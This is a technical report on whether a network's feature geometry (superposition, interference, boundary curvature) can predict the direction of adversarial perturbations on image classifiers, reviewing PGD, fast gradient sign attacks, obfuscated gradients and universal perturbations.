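# Predicting the direction of adversarial attacks from a network's feature geometry

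## What it means to predict an attack direction

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture, as a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that changes the network's answer but not the correct answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would push a picture into a chosen wrong class and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. In one set of their pictures, the classifier AlexNet labels every altered image an ostrich.

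An adversarial perturbation is a vector, with a length and a direction. The attack direction is the direction in which it points in input space, regardless of its length. Much of the harm seems to come from this direction. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51% were still classified correctly. The question is whether the attack direction can be worked out in advance from the way a network arranges its features in its internal space.

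### Perturbations and how attackers find them

The input x is a list of d numbers, and adding the perturbation δ gives the altered input x + δ. The budget ε is the largest size δ may have, measured in a stated norm. The two common norms are ℓ2, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, while shifting one pixel by 1 gives a norm of 1 either way. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the small shift to every pixel but not the large shift to one, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the single-pixel change.

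Researchers also use the budget as a proxy for the condition that the correct answer stays the same. With photographs, they assume that such a small change doesn't alter what the object is. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also built an artificial task in which they checked the condition directly by recomputing the correct class after each perturbation.

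The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. A margin is the difference between two classes' logits. If the correct class's logit is 2 higher than another class's, a perturbation must reduce that margin by more than 2 to make the other class score higher.

Attackers find such a perturbation using the input gradient, a vector that measures how fast a network output changes with each input value. They usually take the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. PGD works as follows.

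1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Turn the gradient into a step. For an ℓ∞ budget, keep only the sign of each entry; for an ℓ2 budget, divide the gradient by its length. Multiply by a step size α and add the result to the current point.
4. Pull the result back within the budget. For ℓ∞, clip each value to within ε of where it began; for ℓ2, shrink δ to length ε if it has grown longer. Clip pixels to their valid range as well.
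5. Go back to step 2.

In symbols, for an ℓ∞ budget,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

where t counts the steps, y is the correct class, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π is the pulling back in step 4. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer and steps down it instead of up. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, took 50 steps of size ε/4 and restarted five times. The share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget is its robust accuracy. It is an upper estimate, since somebody may yet find a stronger attack.

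The attack direction depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. If the loss were linear in the input, the best ℓ2 perturbation would point along the gradient, and the best ℓ∞ perturbation would point along the signs of the gradient's entries, which is generally a different direction.

An input can also have more than one attack direction. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at very similar losses, but the angles between pairs of end points were close to 90°. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Predicting an attack direction therefore requires fixing the norm and the budget, and usually the wrong class too.

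### Features as directions that overlap

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation vector h. The latent space is the space of activation vectors at a chosen layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe this space in terms of features, properties of the input such as a dog's snout or a left-facing curve. On their account the network represents each property along a direction of its own, the feature direction, and the activation vector is roughly a weighted sum:

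h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is how strongly the feature is present. Computing the strengths from pixels may take a lot of nonlinear computation, and only the last step, from strengths to activations, is a sum. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Apparent exceptions include representations of days and months that lie on a circle, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, though they add that the interpretation is contested.

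A bottleneck is a layer with few dimensions through which all information must pass. Its width is m, and k is the number of classes. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more features than the layer has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles. This is common; ResNet-18, an image network that Stevinson and colleagues give as an example, computes 1,000 class logits from 512 numbers.

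The overlap can be small. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, limits how small the overlap can be. Among n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair has an inner product with an absolute value of √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more. For 1,000 directions in 512 dimensions, this minimum is 0.031, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°.

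What overlap does to a network follows from a short calculation. To read off feature j, a later layer can project h onto vⱼ. With all directions of length 1, the product vⱼ · vⱼ equals 1, and

vⱼ · h = aⱼ(vⱼ · vⱼ) + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over every feature i other than j. The readout is the true strength plus an error. That error is interference, the effect that one feature has on the readout of another because their directions overlap.

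Shi and colleagues work through the smallest useful example, three directions spaced 120° apart in a plane. Each pair has inner product −½, the smallest overlap the Welch bound allows for three directions in two dimensions.

| Strengths a₁, a₂, a₃ | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the errors are negative, and a later layer that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the strengths exactly. When two are present, the readout for each is half its strength. When all three are present equally, their directions cancel and h is the zero vector, as it is for an empty input, so no later computation can distinguish the two inputs.

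The feature geometry is the set of lengths of the feature directions and angles between them, which the Gram matrix records as a table of inner products. In the example, the table has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. Rotating the whole arrangement changes every vector but not the table. If a later layer reads a feature along a direction other than the feature's own, the overlaps that matter are those between readout directions and feature directions, which the Gram matrix does not contain. In the last layer of a classifier, researchers can take the readout directions of the classes straight from the weights. In other layers, they have to estimate feature directions, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary.

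Overlap alone does not make an attack possible. Suppose the three features are evidence for three classes, the readouts are the logits, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. With strengths of 0.5, 0.6 and 0, class 2 is correct and wins with a logit of 0.35 against 0.2 for class 1. When the directions are 120° apart, raising the third strength to 0.11 lowers both logits by 0.055, so class 2 still wins. If the third direction instead lies 60° from the first and opposite the second, the same change raises the logit of class 1 to 0.255 and lowers that of class 2 to 0.24. Class 1 then wins, although class 2 still has the most evidence. Whether adding to feature 3 is an attack therefore depends on where its direction lies relative to the other two.

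### Why ordinary inputs do little harm

Most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues give the example that most positions in an image contain no dog's head. On natural data, the interference sum therefore has few nonzero terms, and each is small. Networks can also learn negative biases, constants that push weak readouts below zero so that the next step removes them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that this defence depends on the total interference staying small, and that an attacker can choose terms that all add up in the same direction.

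As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 feature directions are spread as evenly as 512 dimensions allow, so that a typical overlap between two of them is 0.031. Three other features present at strength 1 would then typically change the readout of feature j by less than 0.1. Now suppose an attacker can change the feature strengths directly, by a total of at most 1 in ℓ2 norm. Putting the whole change into feature j raises its readout by 1. Leaving feature j unchanged and altering the other 999 features, each in proportion to its overlap with j, raises the readout by √(1000/512 − 1), or about 0.98, even though most of the individual changes are tiny. Real attackers control pixels rather than feature strengths, and the earlier layers limit which combinations they can reach, so this figure describes the most favourable case for them.

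Gorton and Lewis link this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Shi and colleagues describe guarantees that cover every sufficiently sparse signal, including the worst one, provided the directions are suitable and the decoder solves an optimisation problem for each input. Gorton and Lewis's claim that the guarantees cover random conditions but not adversarial ones is therefore too strong. An attacker can still get around the guarantees by activating many features at once, and they do not apply to an ordinary network layer, which does not run such a decoder.

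### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Vulnerability measures describe how small a perturbation can be and still change a network's prediction, or how far robust accuracy falls at a given perturbation budget. They don't specify the perturbation's direction, and two networks with the same robust accuracy may have quite different attack directions.

Correctly predicting an attack's direction does not explain why the attack points that way. A small linear classifier has an exact formula for the best perturbation, but Shi and colleagues caution that the formula does not by itself establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. To establish that, an experimenter has to change the feature geometry and see whether the attack changes with it.

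A perturbation transfers when it was made for one network but also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found that digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a second, smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as large as those alterations never fooled the second network, and noise more than four times as large fooled it only 5% of the time. Transfer shows that two networks share a weakness, but it doesn't explain where the shared direction comes from.

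This report is mainly about the direction of the perturbation, and it covers the other three questions only where they affect that one. The input gradient already gives an attacker a direction to try, so the test for feature geometry is whether it adds information about the direction that the gradient doesn't provide.

### Scoring a predicted direction

The usual score is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In high dimensions a random guess scores close to zero. If we choose the axes so that the first one points in the true attack direction, the cosine of a random vector of length 1 is its first entry. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each entry is typically about 1/√d in size. For a colour image of 32 by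 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and a typical random cosine is about 0.018 in size. A score of 0.3 would therefore be much better than chance, though far from a perfect prediction.

The cosine also determines how much longer than the best perturbation a guess must be to cross the boundary between two classes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, a guess whose direction has cosine c with the best one must be 1/c times as long, so a cosine of 0.5 means twice the length. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case one, where d is the number of input dimensions, provided the boundary does not curve too sharply. For the 784-pixel digits that is a factor of about 28, which is consistent with half the answers staying the same under noise sixteen times the size of the attack.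 Partial knowledge lowers the factor considerably, to about ten if an attacker searches for the best perturbation within a random subspace that has only 1% of the input's dimensions.

A prediction can specify how the pixels change in input space or how the activation vector moves in latent space, Δh = h(x + δ) − h(x). A layer with fewer dimensions than the input maps many different perturbations to the same displacement, so two attacks that are orthogonal in input space may be identical in latent space.

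Scores in latent space also need more careful interpretation. In a bottleneck of width 2, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.64, so a score that would be remarkable in pixel space means little there. And if the last layer is linear, any perturbation that switches the lead from one class to another must move h partly along the difference between their readout directions, whatever the other classes' directions are. Some agreement with that difference is therefore guaranteed for any successful attack.

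## What the gradient explains and what it leaves open

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a way to compute an attack direction from the gradient in a single step. They argued that the step works, and that networks are vulnerable, because networks behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations of the vulnerability had pointed to extreme nonlinearity and overfitting.

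### How small changes add up

A linear classifier computes a score w · x + b, where w is a list of n weights, one per input. A perturbation δ changes the score by

w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the whole perturbation is

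δ = ε · sign(w)

The score rises by ε times the number of weights, n, times their average size. With 1,000 weights of average size 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the change to each input, the rise is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. If all the weights are the same size, random noise that adds or subtracts 0.01 at each input typically moves the score by only about 0.03, because most of the contributions cancel. The attacker's gain grows in proportion to n, while the effect of noise grows only in proportion to √n.

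For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss, which gives δ = ε · sign(∇L). This fast gradient sign method is equivalent to PGD with one full-sized step. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it is exactly the best ℓ∞ attack. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised a logistic regression model's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, it made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of images across all ten digits.

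Training on noise of the same size hardly helped. The error rate on attacked images was still 86.2%, while training on the attacks reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise has an expected inner product of zero with any fixed direction, so training on it rarely exposes the network to the changes that cause errors.

### How the norm changes the best direction

The same reasoning gives the best direction, and the rise it produces, for other norms. Let g be the gradient of the score.

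| What the budget limits | Best direction | Largest rise in the score |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single change (ℓ∞) | The signs of g | ε × the sum of the absolute entries of g |
| The length of δ (ℓ2) | g itself | ε × the length of g |
| The sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) | The one input with the largest absolute entry | ε × that entry's absolute value |

The factor after ε in the last column is the dual norm of g, which *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) defines as the largest inner product that g can have with a vector of norm 1. If g is (3, −1, 0.5), the best directions under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms are (1, −1, 1), (3, −1, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0), and the score rises by 4.5ε, about 3.2ε and 3ε respectively.

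When the input has many dimensions, the attack directions for different norms can be far apart. If the gradient g has 1,000 normally distributed entries, its cosine similarity is about 0.8 with the ℓ∞ direction and only about 0.1 with the ℓ1 direction. A researcher who predicted the gradient perfectly but compared it with ℓ∞ attacks would therefore measure a cosine similarity of about 0.8, even on a linear classifier.

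### How far linearity explains the vulnerability

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that a linear classifier is vulnerable only if its class boundary is also tilted so that it lies close to the data. If two classes of image differ by 0.5 at each of the 1,000 inputs, always in the direction of the weight's sign, their typical scores differ by 50, and a shift of 1.0 in the score changes almost no answers. The shift matters only if the gap between the classes' scores is small compared with the sum of the weights' absolute values.

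The linear view works well for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step is enough, with a perturbation roughly 1/√d as long as the input. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that networks trained in a simplified setting are approximately linear in a similar way.

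Evidence from other trained networks is mixed on whether a network is close to linear around an image. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many pieces the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crossed. It crossed many, and more than lines in random directions did, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measured how far the logits strayed from a linear approximation in networks trained to resist attacks. The logits stayed close to the approximation, though less so in adversarial directions than in random ones. The two findings are compatible, since a function can change slope many times and still stay near a straight line. Reducing linearity does not seem to help either, since less linear classifiers are not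 more robust, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

### A local direction without a cause

The gradient of a linear classifier is w at every input, so an attacker needs to compute it only once. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image and along the path of an attack, so PGD recomputes it at every step.

The gradient can also fail to reflect the effect of larger changes to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining predictions, describes this as saturation, where an input can affect the output substantially but have a gradient near zero because the function is flat at that point. For example, if the output equals x up to a maximum of 1, the gradient at x = 3 is zero, but reducing x to 0 would lower the output by 1.

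Even an accurate gradient doesn't show where its entries come from. In the earlier example of three feature directions 120° apart, the gradient of feature 1's readout with respect to the feature strengths is (1, −½, −½). The two negative entries are interference, and the network could remove them if it had a third dimension. But a classifier with enough dimensions can have the same gradient if it learned from data in which features 2 and 3 are evidence against feature 1. The same attack works on both classifiers, but adding a dimension would help only if the negative entries come from interference.

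Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an example in which adversarial vulnerability comes entirely from the data. The label is +1 or −1, and one input matches it in, say, 95% of cases. Each of d other inputs is a normally distributed number with variance 1, whose mean is η for one class and −η for the other. With 10,000 such inputs and η = 0.03, each is nearly useless alone, but a classifier that takes the sign of their average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak input by 0.06 against the label reverses the average, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. This classifier has no hidden layer, so no features share dimensions, but its gradient still shows the attacker which way to shift each input.

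### Useless gradients in vulnerable networks

A network can lack a useful gradient without being any safer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made the gradient misleading or unusable. Some included steps that cannot be differentiated, some added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits on the attack that the defenders had set.

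Some defences clean the image before classifying it. The cleaned image is close to the original, so Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally but treated it as if it did nothing when they computed the gradient. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that its gradients were obfuscated.

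They also listed symptoms of the problem, such as an attack failing on some images even with an unlimited budget, or an attack made without access to the network doing better than one made with access. Researchers still check for these symptoms. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, found that attacks transferred from other models did worse than direct ones, which suggests that the detector's gradients are informative.

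The problem can also arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to recognise whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One of them, a ResNet-20, had a gradient of exactly zero at the start of the attack on all 1,000 bubbles tested. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and the network's probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that they had been rounded to exactly those values. Mahmood and colleagues avoided this by using a loss based on the difference between the two logits.

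In another case, *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images. The attack did about as well when random noise replaced the defence's gradient, which suggests that the defence appeared robust because its gradient was poor. An attack direction can therefore exist even when the usual gradient doesn't reveal it. An account based on the weights might still identify that direction, although attackers also have methods that use no gradients.

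### Logit gradients that can be changed at will

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes nothing in the result:

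exp(zᵢ + g) / Σ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves every probability, prediction and loss value the same, but it changes the gradient of each logit by ∇g, which can be any pattern the designer likes. This is practical, since *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes models trained so that their input gradients highlight an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy.

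The manipulation makes the gradient of a single logit unreliable as an explanation, but it does not protect the network from attack. The term g cancels in the margin between two classes, so the gradients of the margin and the loss stay the same.

A sound account of attacks based on feature geometry has to use the differences between readout directions, because the inner products between those directions are not enough on their own to predict an attack. Adding the same vector u to every class's readout direction changes the inner products, but it raises every logit by the same amount, u · h, so no prediction changes. The differences between readout directions also stay the same.

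### Gradients that highlight the wrong pixels

Many methods for explaining a prediction assume that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by ranking each image's pixels by gradient size. They trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones, then compared their accuracy. For ordinary ResNets on two photograph datasets, the bottom-ranked pixels were more useful whenever the new networks were given less than 40% of each image. But the gradients of small networks trained on house numbers did rank the pixels sensibly. For adversarially trained networks, the top-ranked pixels were consistently more useful.

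Real photographs don't come with labels showing which pixels matter, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset where this is known. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a fixed pattern that carries no information. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the top block.

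They call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. They proved that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer, where the gradient is equally large at every position that is informative in some image and zero everywhere else. This gradient is a poor explanation of why the network classified the image correctly, but it is still useful to an attacker because it accurately predicts how a small change would alter the score, even in the uninformative block.

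### Why robust networks have more readable gradients

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have gradients that look much more meaningful to people than the noisy gradients of ordinary networks, and researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier to guide an image generator. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attempts to reconstruct private training data, finds that more robust models generally have more recognisable structure in the gradients used for reconstruction.

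*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation. Realistic images fill a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Small random noise pushes an image partly along this surface and partly off it. Srinivas and colleagues proved that if a network responds little to the part off the surface, its gradient must lie mostly along the surface. Following the gradient then changes the image realistically.

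Srinivas and colleagues tested this on small photographs with several kinds of robust training. Mild robust training reduced the networks' sensitivity to changes off the surface and left their sensitivity along it about the same. Stronger training reduced both, and accuracy fell sharply. The gradients most resembled those of an image-generating model when the training was of intermediate strength. The researchers acknowledge having no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect.

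The tidy appearance may come partly from the norm used in training. Lunk and colleagues analysed a close variant of adversarial training for networks with one hidden layer. With an ℓ∞ budget, this variant penalises the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. The penalty favours gradients in which most entries are near zero. In their experiments, ℓ2 adversarial training did not make gradients sparser.

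Meaningful gradients also do not imply that a network arranges its classes as people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a network assigns to a class. The two sets of directions agreed at chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

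Adversarial training shows that the attack direction depends on what the network has learned as well as on the image. But training changes many things besides the angles between features, so we cannot conclude that the angles are responsible.

### Three tests for a geometric account

An attacker can soon get around each of these limits. For a very small perturbation, the best ℓ2 direction is that of the margin's gradient, whatever the network's features are. Any correct account must therefore predict this direction, but doing so does not yet add anything. In a small linear network, the geometric formula is the margin gradient written in another form. Stevinson and colleagues argue that earlier explanations make few quantitative predictions about attacks. Feature geometry can do better only if it predicts the gradient before anyone has computed it, and there are three ways to test whether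 it does.

An open question is whether feature geometry can predict the attack direction before the input is seen. To test this, a researcher could choose two classes, derive a direction from the network's weights or training data, and measure its cosine similarity with PGD attacks on new images. A random direction is too easy to beat, so the prediction should be compared with the average gradient over other images of the same class, and should do better. That average doesn't require the new image either, and for a linear classifier it predicts the attack direction perfectly.

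An open question is whether feature geometry can predict attacks across separately trained networks. Two networks may represent the same features with the same angles between them, even if one latent space is rotated relative to the other. To test this, a researcher would use the geometry of one network to predict attacks on the other without computing the other's gradients. The baseline would be an ordinary transfer attack, which uses the first network's gradient. A good account should also predict which pairs of networks will share attacks.

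A researcher can test whether feature geometry still predicts the attack direction after the geometry is deliberately changed. They could narrow a bottleneck, or change which features occur together in the training data, and write down beforehand how the attack direction should turn. The new direction can also be computed from the new network's gradient, but only once that network exists. Narrowing a layer may also lower accuracy and shrink the margins, so the experiment needs comparison networks in which accuracy and margins change but the angles between features do not. If the attacks turn as predicted in the altered networks and do not turn in the comparison networks, the geometry is a cause of their direction.

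## Image directions that serve both accuracy and attack

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found directions in image space that change a network's answer in much the same way for many different images. An attacker can use them to partly predict the attack direction before seeing the image. The paper also found that networks use the same directions to classify ordinary images correctly. Its method measures how the boundary between two classes curves, an idea from earlier work on universal perturbations.

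### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that alters how a network classifies most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such perturbations by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation v failed on an image, they computed the smallest extra change that would push the altered image across a class boundary. They added this change to v and brought v back within the size limit, continuing until v worked on enough of the images.

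They limited the change to 10 per pixel, on a scale of about 0 to 255, and built each perturbation from 10,000 photographs. On 50,000 new photographs, the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted class changes) was between 78% and 94% for six networks. A perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still fooled one network on more than 30% of new images. The same network can have several distinct universal perturbations. Five built from the same images in different orders had cosine similarities of at most 0.1 with one another.

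To explain why one perturbation works on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. This vector meets the class boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They stacked the vectors in a matrix and took its singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the collection they account for. They found that a few directions accounted for most of it.

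They then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the top 100 directions and scaled it to an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4% of a typical image's length. It fooled the network on 38% of images not used in the decomposition. A random vector of the same length from the whole image space fooled the network on 10%, and the universal perturbation on about 85%.

### How a curved boundary helps the attacker

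Moosavi-Dezfooli and some of the same colleagues first tried to explain these results by assuming flat boundaries. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), they proved that if the vectors at right angles to the boundary lie almost entirely in a subspace of m dimensions, a perturbation in a single direction can change the network's label for most images. Its length is roughly √m times the distance to the boundary, compared with about √d times for random noise. But in deep networks m was larger than the number of classes, and the bound was too loose to explain perturbations as small as the ones they had found.

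Curvature closes the gap. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the boundary, and let v be a direction at right angles to the shortest path across. If the boundary is flat, moving along v never reaches it. If it bends towards the image, so that after a sideways move of length s the remaining distance is 1 − cs²/2, then moving along v reaches the boundary at

s = √(2/c)

For a curvature c of 0.5, the perturbation has length 2, and moving along −v works equally well. This is twice the length of the best perturbation for this image. But if the boundary bends the same way along v near most other images, the same perturbation works on them too. In this example, v is at right angles to the gradient at the original image, so that gradient does not help find v.

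The general result applies when the boundary bends towards nearly every image, with curvature at least κ, along most directions in the same m-dimensional subspace. With the distance to the boundary again set to 1, there is then a universal perturbation of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ. The proof shows that one can be found by picking a random vector from that subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated the curved directions from only 100 training images, and random vectors from the subspace they span fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. These vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. Random vectors from the subspace of boundary-facing directions, which ignores curvature, fooled it less often.

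The curvature values are less certain. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 curvature formula on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where every curvature is exactly 1. The formula's average error was about 150, though they allow that the earlier studies may still have computed correct values for their own cases. Using their own formula, they confirmed that curved boundaries are associated with vulnerability and that adversarial training flattens the boundary. They also found that the boundary near an attacked image bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. On average, they found, it bends away in ordinary networks, so the directions behind universal perturbations are exceptions.

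### Finding the directions that belong to a class

Jetley and colleagues adapted the curvature method to find separate directions for each class. Their algorithm uses DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps straight towards it.

1. Take every image that the network assigns to some class other than c.
2. Use DeepFool to move the image to the boundary between its class and c.
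3. At that point, compute the Hessian of the margin, meaning the logit of c minus the logit of the original class. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as each pixel changes.
4. Average the Hessians over all the images.
5. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average. Each eigenvector is a direction in image space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along it.

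The Hessian for a small colour image has more than nine million entries. Jetley and colleagues used the difference between gradients at two nearby points to compute the Hessian's product with a vector, which is all the eigenvector calculation needs, without storing the full matrix. This also avoids a problem with piecewise linear networks, whose boundaries have zero or undefined curvature at any exact point, because the difference measures the bend over a short distance.

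Jetley and colleagues also simplified the geometry by leaving out the step that removes the part of the Hessian pointing through the boundary. Strictly, a boundary's curvature concerns only directions that run along it, and those directions differ from image to image. Without the removal step, their eigenvalues measure how fast the margin bends along a direction, whether or not the direction runs along the boundary.

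Around a boundary point z, the margin along an eigenvector d of length 1 is approximately

margin(z + s·d) ≈ s(g · d) + ½λs²

where g is the gradient at z and λ the curvature. The constant term is missing because the margin is zero on the boundary. When s is large enough, the last term dominates, and it has the same sign whether s is positive or negative. Jetley and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Moving far enough either way along a direction with positive curvature should turn images into class c, moving along one with negative curvature should turn images of class c into something else, and moving along a flat direction should do nothing.

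### Class scores along one direction

All three predictions held for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. For example, the most curved direction for the class "frog" looks like a faint pattern of diamond stripes, with no visible connection to frogs, yet adding it to a picture of a deer makes the network classify it as a frog. Subtracting the pattern has much the same effect. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because contrast often reverses in nature, as with a black bird and a white bird against the same blue sky. Networks trained on digits need not show this symmetry, because the contrast in those images is always the same.

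When they plotted the frog score against the distance moved, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score therefore behaves approximately like a sum,

score of c ≈ G(component of the image along d) + H(everything else)

where G and H are two separate functions. This accounts for an oddity in the earlier work on universal perturbations, which moved images of many different classes into a few dominant ones. If a direction is tied to one class, it pushes almost any image towards that class.

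The sum also implies that the slope of the score along d depends only on how much of d the image already contains, so a single inner product is enough to estimate that part of the gradient for a new image. Because G is roughly symmetric, the slope is positive for some images and negative for others. The average gradient over many images could therefore cancel to nearly zero along d, even though each image is sensitive to it. Curvature would still identify d, so it may be a better predictor than the average gradient.

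### Accuracy and attacks in the same subspace

To test whether a network needs little besides the curved directions, Jetley and colleagues projected images onto the space spanned by a chosen number of directions per class and measured accuracy. A relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough to recover most of the network's accuracy, and the sign of their curvature made little difference. The flattest directions contributed little until nearly the whole image space was included.

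Accuracy on training and test images was almost the same over the most curved directions. The gap that signals overfitting appeared only as less important directions were added. What the network learned about the curved directions therefore holds for new images, and its vulnerability along them does not come from memorising the training set.

They next measured how much of a perturbation's length lies in each subspace. They tested DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method, universal perturbations and saliency maps, and the perturbations from all four were concentrated in the subspaces that the network uses for classification. For comparison, a random vector has about 18% of its length in a 100-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all rely on gradients. The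 first two attacks step along gradients, universal perturbations add up DeepFool steps, and saliency maps are gradients of a class's score.

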